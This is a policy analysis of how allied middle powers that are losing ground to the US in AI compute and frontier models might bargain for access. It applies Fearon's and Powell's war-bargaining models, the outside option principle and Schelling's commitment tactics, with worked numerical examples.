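# Credible outside options and the bargaining power of allies falling behind an AI leader

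## The allies, the AI leader and the bargain between them

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject of foreign policy once a handful of companies, most of them American, pulled ahead in building it. Governments elsewhere now depend on those companies for systems they want in their hospitals, ministries and armies. Many of these governments are allies of the United States. Their countries are rich and technically advanced, and their firms make machines and materials that the American AI industry relies on, but their own AI developers are small. The bargaining problem is what such an ally can obtain from the United States, and whether it can obtain more by threatening a step that would hurt both sides.

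In this report, the AI leader is the state whose companies hold the strongest AI systems and whose lead is growing. At the end of 2026, that is the United States. A middle power is an advanced economy other than the United States and China, such as Japan, South Korea, the UK, Canada or the Netherlands. The European Union (EU) negotiates as if it were a single state on trade and often on technology. A declining ally is a friendly state whose power relative to the AI leader is falling. Most of the middle powers discussed here are declining allies.

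A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so a model can drop off the frontier without getting any worse. Developers usually keep such models on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so they can also cut off that access. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and run the model without the developer's permission, and nobody can switch off a downloaded copy. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

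### What each side wants

Allies want dependable access to frontier models and to the chips that run them. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI for use in their governments and economies. (By July 2026 Ball was working for OpenAI, which sells such access.) If Leicht and Ball are right, access matters more to an ally than owning a national model, but the access has to last. A tax office, for example, cannot rebuild its work around a system it may lose access to. In June 2026 an American export-control order led the developer Anthropic to temporarily suspend two of its best models.

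Besides access to AI systems, allies want a say in how the systems work on their territory, where the data go and which uses the supplier permits. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes the danger as dependence turning into "subordination", in which a country keeps its formal sovereignty but loses practical control over the systems that run its industry, defence and health care. The danger grows over time because staff learn one supplier's tools and data accumulate in them, which makes switching expensive.

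Allies also rely on the United States for security. Japan, South Korea and most of Europe have long had its military protection, and they now have a newer security need that concerns AI itself. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the agencies wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). An ally without its own frontier models has to rely on others, in practice the United States, to learn what attackers will soon be able to do.

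The United States also wants things from its allies, starting with physical inputs. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography systems (the machines that print circuits onto silicon), optics, measuring equipment, wafers, chemicals and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. Taiwan contributes even more, because a single foundry there makes the chips that provide almost all the computing power behind notable AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

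The United States also has an interest in allied markets. Companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres need customers to pay for them, and rich allied countries are an obvious place to find them. According to Brookings, EU public bodies alone buy about €2 trillion of goods, works and services a year. Only a small part of that is AI, but size gives the buyer some influence, and large American technology companies have already changed their behaviour for access to the European market.

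Finally, Washington wants support against China, mainly through Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains from minerals to models. Its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling partners they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation, but the draft does not mention China, and Brookings points out that the wording could equally cover a scheme that allies set up among themselves. If that reading is right, the leader would also be asking its allies not to organise separately.

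Companies, not governments, own most of the inputs an ally might offer or withhold. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record where each country has a position. Firms with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine positions, but only one of them involves production in Switzerland. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while four are located in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov stress that neither a firm's headquarters nor the location of its production is enough to show that the government controls the activity. A minister who threatens to stop an export therefore needs the legal power to do it, and possibly the willingness to confront one of the country's most valuable companies.

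### How far power has shifted

Training and running frontier models takes enormous amounts of computing power, or compute. The research group Epoch AI tracks AI chips through customs records and production data. Its *Geopolitics of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That leaves roughly 18% for all other countries, allied or not. The American share has been rising, and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news service's report on the same research.

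Those figures are based on where chips are located. Counting by owner gives a similar picture. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of their machines are in allied countries, so a data centre in Frankfurt or Osaka may be American-owned.

Germany, Japan and France used to be leaders in supercomputing, but by May 2025 Epoch AI found them playing only marginal roles in the large clusters used for AI. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe together appear to contain less computing power than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. It also describes the American lead as fragile, because power grids, permits and local opposition are slowing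 construction in the United States. That gives Washington a reason to care about partners with spare land and electricity, although the paper names the Gulf states, rather than Europe or Japan, as the ones courting developers.

Spending suggests that the gap will keep widening for at least a few years. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly three times as much as in 2024 (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). With SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, the total could reach $828 billion, according to a late-October calculation based on the companies' own forecasts (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). In the third quarter, the first four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year before (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*).

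Allied programmes are small by comparison. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven very large AI data centres, which it calls "gigafactories". It offers up to €10 billion of public money and hopes to attract at least €20 billion from investors, for a total of about $35 billion. The four American firms spent that much roughly every fifteen days during the third quarter, and the first gigafactories will probably not open until mid-2028. Japan's main effort, Noetra, has the backing of 44 companies and organisations and plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips. It aims to have a model for robots around fiscal year 2030. In South Korea, domestic consortia compete for public support to build national models.

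The American figures overstate American spending on AI at home, because some of the money goes to other things and some pays for buildings abroad. The boom may also not last. Four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's tally spent more cash in the third quarter than their operations brought in, and on October 30 the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of such worries. Several banks still expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027. Even if American spending halved, it would be more than ten times the whole European tender.

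The models are harder to compare. Using its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. The best Chinese models, the nearest competitors, matched the best American ones seven months later on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it put the lag at about eight months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) put it at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

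Other measures show the gap narrowing. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6% in performance in June 2026, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). By October, the state-owned China Daily put the gap at around 3% (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). These percentages and the delay in months can both be right, because on a test with a maximum score, the stronger model runs out of room to improve and the weaker one catches up, even if it gets there many months later. For an ally deciding whose model to depend on, the delay in months is probably more useful, since it shows how long the ally would wait for an ability that Americans already have.

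Epoch AI estimated in May that the best open-weight models ran only about four months behind the best closed ones in the first months of 2026. In cyber capabilities, which matter most for security, the lag was six to seven months as of October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

No ally has a model at the frontier. By the South Korean science ministry's count, the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight. That is a respectable result for a country of South Korea's size, but its systems remain below the best American and Chinese ones. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) names France's Mistral as Europe's best answer to the American developers and highlights PLaMo, Sakana and Rakuten in Japan. Sakana says that one of its systems can match Anthropic's Mythos model, but it does so by using American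 developers' models as interchangeable parts. Officials told Axios in June that Japan, like China, had narrowed the gap faster than intelligence agencies expected. The case that allies are losing ground therefore rests mainly on compute and money, where the trend is hard to dispute, and much less on test scores.

### Why growing allies can still decline

The allies' decline is relative and doesn't mean that they are getting poorer or that their AI is getting worse. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If global sales keep growing at that rate and an ally doubles its own purchases of compute every year, its share of new compute falls by 20% a year (2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8). After three years, the ally is buying eight times as much compute as at the start, but its share has fallen by almost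 half.

An ally's share matters in bargaining because each side's position depends on what it could do without the other. An ally that used to provide a tenth of something the leader needed and now provides a twentieth is easier to ignore, even if its output has grown. Relative position also matters in security, because older defences have to stop newer attacks. For many other purposes, the share is irrelevant. For example, a hospital that reads scans better than it did last year is better off regardless of what happens elsewhere.

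### An ally is not an adversary

Adversaries often bargain with threats, as China has done with the United States over technology. An ally is in a more awkward position because the state it would threaten also protects it. Japan hosts American troops and relies on American nuclear weapons to deter China and North Korea. If Japan cut off exports of chipmaking materials, it would lose income, as China does when it stops a sale. It would also slow the industry that equips the United States and give the United States a reason to doubt it as an ally.

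Brookings expects that even if middle powers presented a joint effort carefully and made no threats, the United States could respond by putting conditions on exports of advanced chips, tightening the rules in cloud contracts or using Section 232, the American trade law that allows tariffs on national-security grounds. It could also use its security relationships to discourage allies from taking part, which wouldn't work on adversaries because they have no American protection to lose.

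The United States and its allies depend on each other. In a serious quarrel, the United States would lose suppliers, bases and intelligence partners, and China would gain. Brookings argues that allies should not use their place in the supply chain to apply pressure, because doing so would invite the confrontation they want to avoid, and that mutual dependence gives all sides a reason for restraint. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, is more willing to speak of leverage. She thinks complete self-reliance in AI is an illusion, but that middle powers have different strengths at different points in the supply chain and can combine them into collective bargaining power. The disagreement is partly about tone, because if the United States shows restraint for fear of losing Dutch machines or Korean memory, it is already responding to an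 unspoken threat.

At the end of 2026, America's allies can make three such threats. An ally could stop or slow exports of the machines, memory and materials that American AI companies need. It could turn to China by adopting Chinese AI systems and withdrawing its support for American technology policy. Or it could build its own frontier models, alone or with others, so that it no longer needs American ones.

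Each option would harm both the ally and the United States in some way. How much bargaining power it gives the ally depends on whether the ally would really go through with it if Washington refused to give way, and whether Washington minds the prospect enough to make concessions to prevent it.

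## How a costly threat sets the size of a concession

A threat can win a concession even if nobody carries it out, and bargaining theory offers a way to work out how large the concession should be. The theory comes from research on war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when fighting is costly for both sides. Whatever a war settles, the two sides could have agreed on the same result beforehand and saved the cost. In Fearon's example, two people bargain over $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is worth $30 to each of them on average (half of $100, minus $20), so neither should accept less than $30, and both do better with any split that gives each of them more than that.

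The same arithmetic applies when the chances are unequal. If one person has a 30% chance of winning, a fight is worth $10 to that person and $50 to the other, so the weaker person can still hold out for $10. At a 20% chance, a fight is worth nothing to the weaker person, so threatening one is pointless.

For an ally and an AI leader, the equivalent of a fight is an action that hurts both, such as an export stop or a turn towards China. A concession is something the leader gives only because of the threat.

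### The one-round model

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, builds on Fearon's work with a game that lasts a single round. Two states, A and B, share a territory worth 1. A holds a share q and B holds the rest. B makes one offer, x, which would become A's new share. A can accept the offer, reject it or go to war. (If A rejects it without fighting, B can either attack or leave things as they are.) In a war, A wins everything with probability p and otherwise loses everything, and the fighting destroys a fraction d of the territory's value. On average, war therefore gives A

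p × (1 − d).

Powell calls A dissatisfied if p(1 − d) is greater than q, meaning that A would get more from fighting than it has now. A state that resents its share still counts as satisfied if war would leave it with even less, and its threats of war are then not credible.

When A is dissatisfied and both sides know all the numbers, B offers exactly p(1 − d). A smaller offer would lead to war, and a larger one would concede more than necessary. A has no reason to hold out for more, because war would bring it the same amount, and Powell notes that A is sure to accept.

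Now let A be an ally and B the AI leader, with p = 0.30 and d = 0.20. Acting is worth 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 to the ally. If the ally holds 0.30, it would lose 0.06 by acting, and the leader knows this, so it offers nothing extra. If the ally holds only 0.15, it would gain 0.09 by acting, so the leader raises its share to 0.24. Both allies can make the same threat, but only the one with the smaller share gets a concession, and it still ends up with less than the other.

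The leader pays because fighting would leave it with less. Paying leaves it with 0.76. In a conflict, it would win 70% of the time and keep 80% of the value, for an average of 0.56. The difference, 0.20, equals the value the conflict would destroy. Since the ally ends up with 0.24 either way, the leader keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. Powell shows that this holds for any numbers, as long as fighting is costly and both sides know the facts, so the leader prefers paying to fighting however large the payment has to be.

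The leader can be dissatisfied too. It would gain from a conflict if its share were below 0.56, meaning the ally's was above 0.44. When the ally's share is between 0.24 and 0.44, neither side would gain by acting, so the division stays as it is. Both sides can't be dissatisfied at once, because a conflict leaves less to share.

In this model, a more destructive threat can cost an ally its concession. Suppose that acting destroyed half of the value instead of a fifth. The leader's payoff from conflict would fall from 0.56 to 0.35, giving it much more reason to avoid conflict. But the ally's payoff would fall from 0.24 to 0.15, which is what the badly treated ally already has, so its concession would disappear. The model uses a single number, d, for the damage to both sides, so whatever makes the action worse for the leader also makes it worse for the ally.

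### Separate costs for the ally and the leader

An export stop or a realignment may hurt one side far more than the other. Powell's reasoning can handle such cases as well as war. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) lists strikes, litigation and economic sanctions alongside war as costly ways of using power. *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, a later handbook chapter by Powell, describes the power in question as "military, economic, or more generally political". A strike is probably the closest parallel to an export stop. The workers lose wages and the employer loses output, and one loss can be much larger than the other.

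Fearon gives each side its own cost. For the ally, acting is then worth p minus its cost, and for the leader, it is worth 1 − p minus its cost. In the example, the ally's cost is 0.06 (20% of 0.30) and the leader's is 0.14 (20% of 0.70). The payoffs are still 0.24 and 0.56, but either cost can now change without changing the other.

If the leader's cost doubles to 0.28, its payoff from conflict falls to 0.42, and it would let the ally have up to 0.58 to avoid one. But the ally's payoff from acting is still 0.24, so a leader that makes the only offer still offers 0.24. If instead the ally's own cost doubles to 0.12, the offer falls to 0.18. If the ally's cost triples, acting is worth only 0.12, less than the 0.15 the ally already has, and the leader offers nothing.

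A threat is credible if the ally would be better off carrying it out than giving in when the leader refuses. The ally's own payoff from acting therefore determines whether its threat is credible, and it also sets the least that the leader must offer. The harm to the leader sets the most that the leader would concede, but even great harm can't make a threat credible if the ally would be better off giving in.

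The ally's share between those two limits depends on how the two sides bargain. In the handbook chapter, the side that makes the offers gives the other only what it could get by fighting and keeps the whole surplus. If the ally could make a final demand instead, it would ask for 0.44 and leave the leader with 0.56. Fearon shows only that a range of acceptable deals exists, here from 0.24 to 0.44, and doesn't say where in it the two sides will settle. An ally of the United States should probably expect the lower end, because American companies and officials write most of the terms on which foreigners use American models. The ally that already holds 0.30 gains nothing even if it makes the final demand, because it will not act if the leader refuses.

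In both Fearon's and Powell's models, there is always a deal that both sides prefer to conflict, because conflict only destroys value. Turning to China is different because China might reward the ally for it. Suppose an ally with 0.15 could get 0.24 from China, and the leader would lose only 0.05 if the ally left. The ally needs 0.09 more to stay, but the leader will give up no more than 0.05, so the ally leaves. The table below compares this case with three others. In each case, the ally starts with 0.15 and the leader with 0.85.

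| Threat | Ally's payoff from acting | Harm to the leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible and very harmful | 0.24 | 0.29 | Concession between 0.09 and 0.29 |
| Credible but barely harmful | 0.24 | 0.05 | No concession, and the ally acts |
| Bluff, but very harmful if carried out | 0.10 | 0.29 | No concession if the leader knows the ally's payoff |
| Bluff and barely harmful | 0.10 | 0.05 | No concession |

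A threat that would harm the leader is easy to mistake for a strong position, even when the ally would not carry it out. A list of inputs that American AI companies could not replace shows how much harm an ally could do by withholding them. Whether the threat is credible also depends on what the ally would lose through forgone sales, American retaliation and reduced military protection.

The size of the dispute also matters because, as Fearon points out, the costs in the model are relative to what the two sides stand to win. Suppose that an export stop would cost an ally $6 billion. In a dispute over something worth $100 billion, the cost is 0.06, so with p = 0.30 acting is worth 0.24. In a dispute over something worth $20 billion, the cost is 0.30, and acting is worth nothing. An ally might therefore credibly threaten an export stop if it were about to lose all access to frontier models,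 but the same threat in a dispute over prices would be a bluff. If access to AI becomes more valuable, threats that are too expensive today could become credible, provided that the ally's chance of getting its way doesn't fall.

### When the leader has to guess

So far we have assumed that the leader knows exactly what acting is worth to the ally. Usually it has to guess, and then, as Powell explains, it must trade risk against return. A larger offer is more likely to satisfy the ally but leaves the leader with less.

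Suppose p is 0.30 and the ally's cost is either 0.02 or 0.10, so that acting is worth either 0.28 or 0.20 to it. The leader can offer 0.28, which the ally will accept either way, and keep 0.72. Or it can offer 0.20. If the ally's cost is high, the ally accepts and the leader keeps 0.80, but if the cost is low, the ally acts and the leader ends up with 0.56. The low offer is better for the leader on average if it thinks the chance that the ally's cost is low is less than one in three. A leader that thinks so makes the low offer and occasionally gets a conflict, even though both sides would have preferred to settle at 0.28.

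The ally can't resolve this by telling the leader its cost. An ally with a high cost would get 0.28 instead of 0.20 if the leader believed its cost was low, so it has a reason to lie, and the leader can't tell its claim from an honest one. Fearon treats this incentive to misrepresent as one of the two main reasons rational states go to war. The other is that states can't bind themselves to keep their agreements.

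Overconfidence causes similar trouble. If both people in the $100 example are sure they would win, each expects $80 from a fight, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. Fearon argues that rational states with the same information would not disagree like this, but the United States and its allies don't have the same information. A Dutch or Japanese ministry may know much more than Washington about how long its companies could manage without American customers, and much less about American stockpiles.

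### How well the model fits an ally

Fearon's model assumes that the two sides can divide what they are bargaining over as finely as they like, an assumption that fits access to AI at least as well as it fits land. A leader can vary how much computing power it sells to an ally, how many months the ally waits for a new model and how long a guarantee of access lasts. It can also offer concessions on other issues, such as lower tariffs. Fearon thinks that linking issues in this way usually makes some compromise possible. Negotiations over AI access are therefore unlikely to fail because no intermediate deal exists.

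The idea of winning is harder to transfer. Powell's states are adversaries, and their war ends the game because the loser disappears. An ally that stops an export still has to deal with the United States the next day. For the ally, p has to stand for the share it expects to have once the dispute is over, rather than its chance of victory, and its cost has to include any retaliation and any damage to its security along the way. Nobody can measure either of these with any precision, so the figure of 0.24 is an illustration, not an estimate for the Netherlands or Japan. The comparison behind it still applies, because an ally that would be worse off after acting than it is now has no credible threat.

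The model also assumes that A keeps its share if nobody fights. That is reasonable for land, but the leader can reduce an ally's access to frontier models without its consent, as the June 2026 suspension showed. An ally with a share of 0.30 is therefore less secure than it appears in Powell's game, because the leader could reduce that share almost to 0.24 before the ally had any reason to act. For a well-treated ally, the ability to hurt the leader limits how much it can lose but does not increase its share.

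*Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (Powell 1996) describes Britain in the 1930s as a declining state that did not know how much a rising state wanted. If Britain stood firm early, it would be stronger in any war that followed, but it might fight a war it could have avoided. In the model, the declining state generally makes a series of concessions to the rising one. The declining state also makes the concessions in Powell's 1999 model, which the 2004 article summarises. It begins each round by attacking or making an offer, and the rising state decides how to respond. If declining states are the ones that make concessions, allies should expect to make them to the United States, although they want to receive them.

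The one-round model shows why this can happen. When the ally holds 0.30 and p = 0.30, neither side is dissatisfied. If p falls to 0.10 while the ally's share stays the same, the leader could get 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 from a conflict, which is more than the 0.70 it has. The leader is now the dissatisfied side, and the ally has to give up 0.02 to keep it from acting.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, by contrast, a state that is weak now but rising has to make concessions to an adversary that is strong for now. This favors the declining side, but an ally falling behind the AI leader is already the weaker party. The two accounts are compatible because in both, the concession goes to whichever side could get more by acting than it has now. In the 1930s that was the rising state, whose share had not caught up with its power. It can also be a weak, declining state if its share is small enough. For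 example, an ally that holds 0.15 and could get 0.24 by acting receives a concession from the leader, even though it is far weaker.

A real ally could be in this position if it has kept an older strength, such as being the only maker of a certain machine, and has gained little from AI so far. Its decline weakens its position, since each fall in p lowers what acting is worth. If p fell from 0.30 to 0.18 with d still at 0.20, acting would be worth 0.144, and an ally with 0.15 would lose its claim to a concession. How quickly that happens, and whether the leader keeps its promises afterwards, depends on how power changes over several rounds.

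A government's payoff can also differ from its country's. In one version of Powell's model, the faction in power decides whether to fight, and winning improves its chance of staying in office. Suppose whoever governs the ally gets 80% of the country's share and the opposition gets 20%. The government has a 50% chance of staying in office if it settles, and a 90% chance if it acts and prevails. With p = 0.30 and d = 0.20 as before, the government will settle only for a national share of about 0.36, although 0.24 would be enough for the country as a whole. The leader would still rather concede 0.36 than face a conflict, because it would concede up to 0.44. A prime minister who would gain votes by standing up to Washington can therefore credibly demand a larger share.

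The effect can also be reversed. If the government confronted the leader and won, but then had only a 30% chance of staying in office, it would settle for about 0.18. This may be the more common case, because the companies that own the inputs can campaign against a government that stops their exports.

Powell presents the one-round model partly to criticise it. If the leader always prefers conceding to fighting, then two states that fully understand each other should never fight. Powell thinks this makes for a strange account of 1939, because Britain became less willing to satisfy Hitler as it learned more about what he wanted. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's designs on the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." Powell's explanation is that states may be unable to commit to a deal they both prefer. Similarly, companies in a contract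 dispute would rather go to arbitration than to court, but only if the loser can't ignore the result and sue anyway.

An American administration could have similar reasons to refuse a demand it could meet. A concession such as guaranteed access to advanced chips might help the ally build a rival model and return later with a stronger demand. Other allies would also see the concession. If conceding 0.09 to one ally leads four more to make the same demand, and their threats are also credible, the leader is deciding whether to concede 0.45 in total. It might then accept a conflict with the first ally, losing 0.29, if it expected this to discourage the rest.

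## When an alternative counts and when it is a bluff

In Powell's model, an ally that would lose by acting gets no concession, however much harm it could do. Economists who study wages and house sales reached nearly the same condition using models in which bargainers take turns making offers instead of fighting, and either can leave for another employer or buyer. A party's outside option is what it gets by leaving and taking its best alternative.

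### The outside option principle

Suppose an ally and the AI leader can create something worth 100 by working together, and would split it 50–50 if neither had another option. Another supplier then offers the ally a deal worth 40. The ally can threaten to leave, but it would lose 10 by leaving, so the leader can ignore the threat and the ally still gets 50. If the other deal is worth 60, the ally would leave for it, so the leader has to give the ally 60 and keeps 40. The leader has no reason to give more, because at 60 the ally gains nothing by leaving.

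According to the outside option principle, an alternative changes the deal only if its holder would do better by taking it. Otherwise, the other side can dismiss a threat to take it as "mere bombast" (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, 1989).

Their model derives the even split instead of assuming it. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and each round of delay shrinks its value to a fraction δ of what it was. A player who rejects an offer makes the next one, so the proposer has to offer exactly what the other could get by waiting a round. If the proposer's share is u, then u = 1 − δu, which gives

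u = 1 / (1 + δ).

With a discount factor of δ = 0.98, the proposer gets 50.5 out of 100 and the other player gets 49.5, and the gap closes as the rounds get shorter. An outside option lets the other player reject an offer and leave instead of waiting for the next round. An option worth 40 doesn't change the split, because leaving would be worse than waiting. If the option is worth 60, leaving is better than waiting, so the proposer must offer at least 60.

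The threshold is 50 only if both sides are equally patient. If each month of delay reduces the value of a deal by 3% for the ally and 1% for the leader, the ally's share falls to about 25. An alternative worth 40 would then raise the ally's share from 25 to 40. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, observes that poor countries tend to be more impatient than rich ones and get worse trade deals as a result. But bargainers can prepare for delay, as unions do with strike funds and firms with stocks of finished goods.

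As in Powell's model, a mediocre alternative can help an ally that gets poor terms and do nothing for one that gets good terms.

Economists used to apply a more generous rule. They gave each side the value of its alternative and then split the rest equally. Suppose the total is 100 and the leader has no alternative. If the ally's alternative is worth 40, 60 remains, and the ally gets 40 + 30 = 70. If the alternative is worth 60, the ally gets 60 + 20 = 80. Under this rule, every improvement in the alternative raises the ally's share, even if the ally would never use it. A government that believed the rule would collect offers from other suppliers just to use them in negotiations with Washington.

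The older rule fits some situations, such as when talks may collapse for reasons neither side controls. In Muthoo's example, a seller values a house at £50,000 and a buyer values it at £70,000, so a sale creates £20,000 to share. If the housing market picks up before they agree, the deal is off, and the seller will make £3,000 elsewhere and the buyer £7,000. That leaves £10,000 to bargain over. Splitting it equally gives the seller a total of £8,000 and the buyer £12,000, although neither would choose to leave for £3,000 or £7,000. An election or a security scare could end talks over AI access in the same way. A second-rate alternative is worth more to the ally when that risk is greater.

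### Which rule people follow

*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the two rules against each other. Pairs of players took turns making offers over how to split £7, which shrank the longer they bargained. One player in each pair could leave and take a fixed sum of £0, £2 or £4. Ignoring the small advantage of moving first, the outside option principle predicts that this player will get £3.50, £3.50 and £4 respectively, while the older rule predicts £3.50, £4.50 and £5.50. The results were closer to the principle's predictions. Most deals stayed near an even split when the option was £2, and gave the player with the option around £4 when it was £4.

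A more recent experiment found a similar pattern in a setting that should favour the older rule. In *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024) had pairs divide 100 tokens, with fixed payments to both players if they failed to agree. When those payments were 30 and 60, the older rule predicted a split of 35 and 65, but the player with the higher payment got barely more than 60. Heinicke and colleagues suspect that a dislike of inequality pulled deals towards an equal split.

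Fairness may therefore explain some of the principle's success. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, also found that people exploit a strong bargaining position less than theory predicts. It is hard to say whether governments do the same. An American official has less reason than a student in a laboratory to see an even split with the Netherlands as natural. If fairness matters less to governments, allies without a good alternative will do worse than these experiments suggest.

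*Honesty and Informal Agreements* extends the comparison to unenforceable deals, which include most promises between governments. A version of the outside option principle again predicted outcomes better than splitting the difference did.

The theory has exceptions. In the standard model, a player can leave only after refusing the other side's offer. If a player can instead leave as soon as the other side refuses its offer, it can present that offer as final. The model then has several possible outcomes, and in some of them the other side believes the ultimatum.

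Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller facing two buyers, which resembles an ally that two powers want on their side. Suppose the ally's cooperation is worth 100 to the United States and 60 to China. The outside option principle predicts that the United States will win it at a price of 60. If it is worth only 40 to China, the price is 50. The strength of the ally's alternative therefore depends on how much China values its cooperation, which the ally doesn't control. Abreu and Manea also find that patient bargainers could settle on any price from 50 to 100, depending on what each expects the others to do. Watson, in *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options*, finds that having an outside option can make its holder worse off if leaving would give the two sides almost as much in total as a deal.

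None of this shows that every alternative is worth having. But the principle gives only a likely outcome, and expectations can lead to a different deal.

### Threats that hurt both sides

An ally that leaves for a deal worth 60 is better off afterwards, but many threats would bring the ally no such gain if carried out. If an ally breaks off cooperation with no other partner waiting, both it and the leader lose. The ally makes such a threat only because the leader may give in first.

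Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguished threats that people would carry out anyway, such as fighting if attacked, from threats they have no reason to carry out, such as calling a costly strike over a few cents. The second kind gives them no reason to act even after the other side refuses. It works only if the person making the threat can change their own incentives, or seem to, so that carrying it out becomes the better choice. A bargainer can therefore gain power by giving up freedom, which Schelling treated as a paradox.

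In one example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows this and holds out for more. The buyer then makes a binding bet with a third person and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. The seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

The seller can undo this trick by pointing out to the third person that the bet will pay nothing if the house sells for $16,000, and offering a small sum to cancel it. An ally's parliament could try a similar trick by passing a law that automatically stops a certain export if the United States cuts off access to frontier models. But parliament can repeal the law, and the exporter whose sales are at stake would ask it to. The law binds the ally only if repeal is slow or politically painful, and Washington knows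 that it is.

Governments have other ways to bind themselves. Schelling noticed that negotiators often make public statements before international talks so that voters will punish any retreat. Union leaders do the same when they persuade members that management can easily afford $2 an hour, because they could then lose their posts for accepting $1.60. A negotiator can also work under instructions that nobody can change in time. In Schelling's example, if the U.S. Congress has fixed the terms and won't meet again before the deadline, the president's negotiators cannot concede, and their foreign counterparts know it.

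The leader can use all of these methods too, and it has an advantage that an ally bargaining with one supplier lacks. The United States deals with dozens of governments over AI access, so it can convincingly say that it would have to repeat a concession everywhere. If both sides bind themselves to incompatible positions, neither can retreat, and they end up with the outcome both wanted to avoid.

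A threatened party can also refuse to discuss the subject of the threat. In Schelling's tariff example, negotiators who have authority to discuss only cheese and cars can't respond to a threat about some other product. American officials could similarly insist on discussing model access with one ministry and chipmaking equipment with another. An ally whose strength lies in equipment needs to get both subjects onto the same agenda.

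Dividing a threat into small steps makes it more believable. Schelling points out that a donor will rarely end a whole aid programme, because the break would be painful for both sides. A small cut for each misuse of funds is more believable, and the first few cuts show that more will follow. For an ally, this suggests answering each new restriction with a limited one of its own, rather than relying on a single drastic response that it would be reluctant to carry out. A leader can also use this method. If it reduces access a little at a time, it may never do anything large enough to trigger the ally's one big threat.

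There is some evidence that binding oneself works. National Affairs' *Credible threats* summarises survey experiments in which British MPs and members of the public considered a Russian invasion of Estonia. Making a nuclear threat automatic could increase its credibility and people's willingness to back down, though the respondents had nothing at stake.

Research on real nuclear threats is less encouraging. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* argues that nuclear weapons are poor tools for forcing a state to change its behavior. Such threats work better if the threatening state could seize what it wants, or could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. An ally can't seize a frontier model that an American company runs, so it needs a threat it could carry out without doing itself much harm. Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*,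 object that the debate neglects selection. States choose when to make threats, so the recorded threats are not a fair sample of what threats can do. The same objection applies to any list of successes and failures by smaller allies.

### The nuclear option experiment

Heinicke and colleagues tested whether a threat to ruin both sides helps the side that holds it. They recruited 742 people online to bargain over 100 tokens, with a minute for each negotiation and a new partner each time. In the baseline version, each player received a known payment if they failed to agree. In the second, player B could respond to a failure by pressing a red button that cut player A's payment to zero and B's own to nine tokens. In the third, B had to activate the button before pressing it, and could do so during the talks as a warning that A would see.

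A selfish player would never press it. B always had at least 30 tokens to fall back on, and these were single encounters with no reputation to protect. To explain why anyone might press the button, Heinicke and colleagues assume that people care about their share as well as their own payoff:

utility = (own share of the total)^θ × (own payoff)^(1 − θ).

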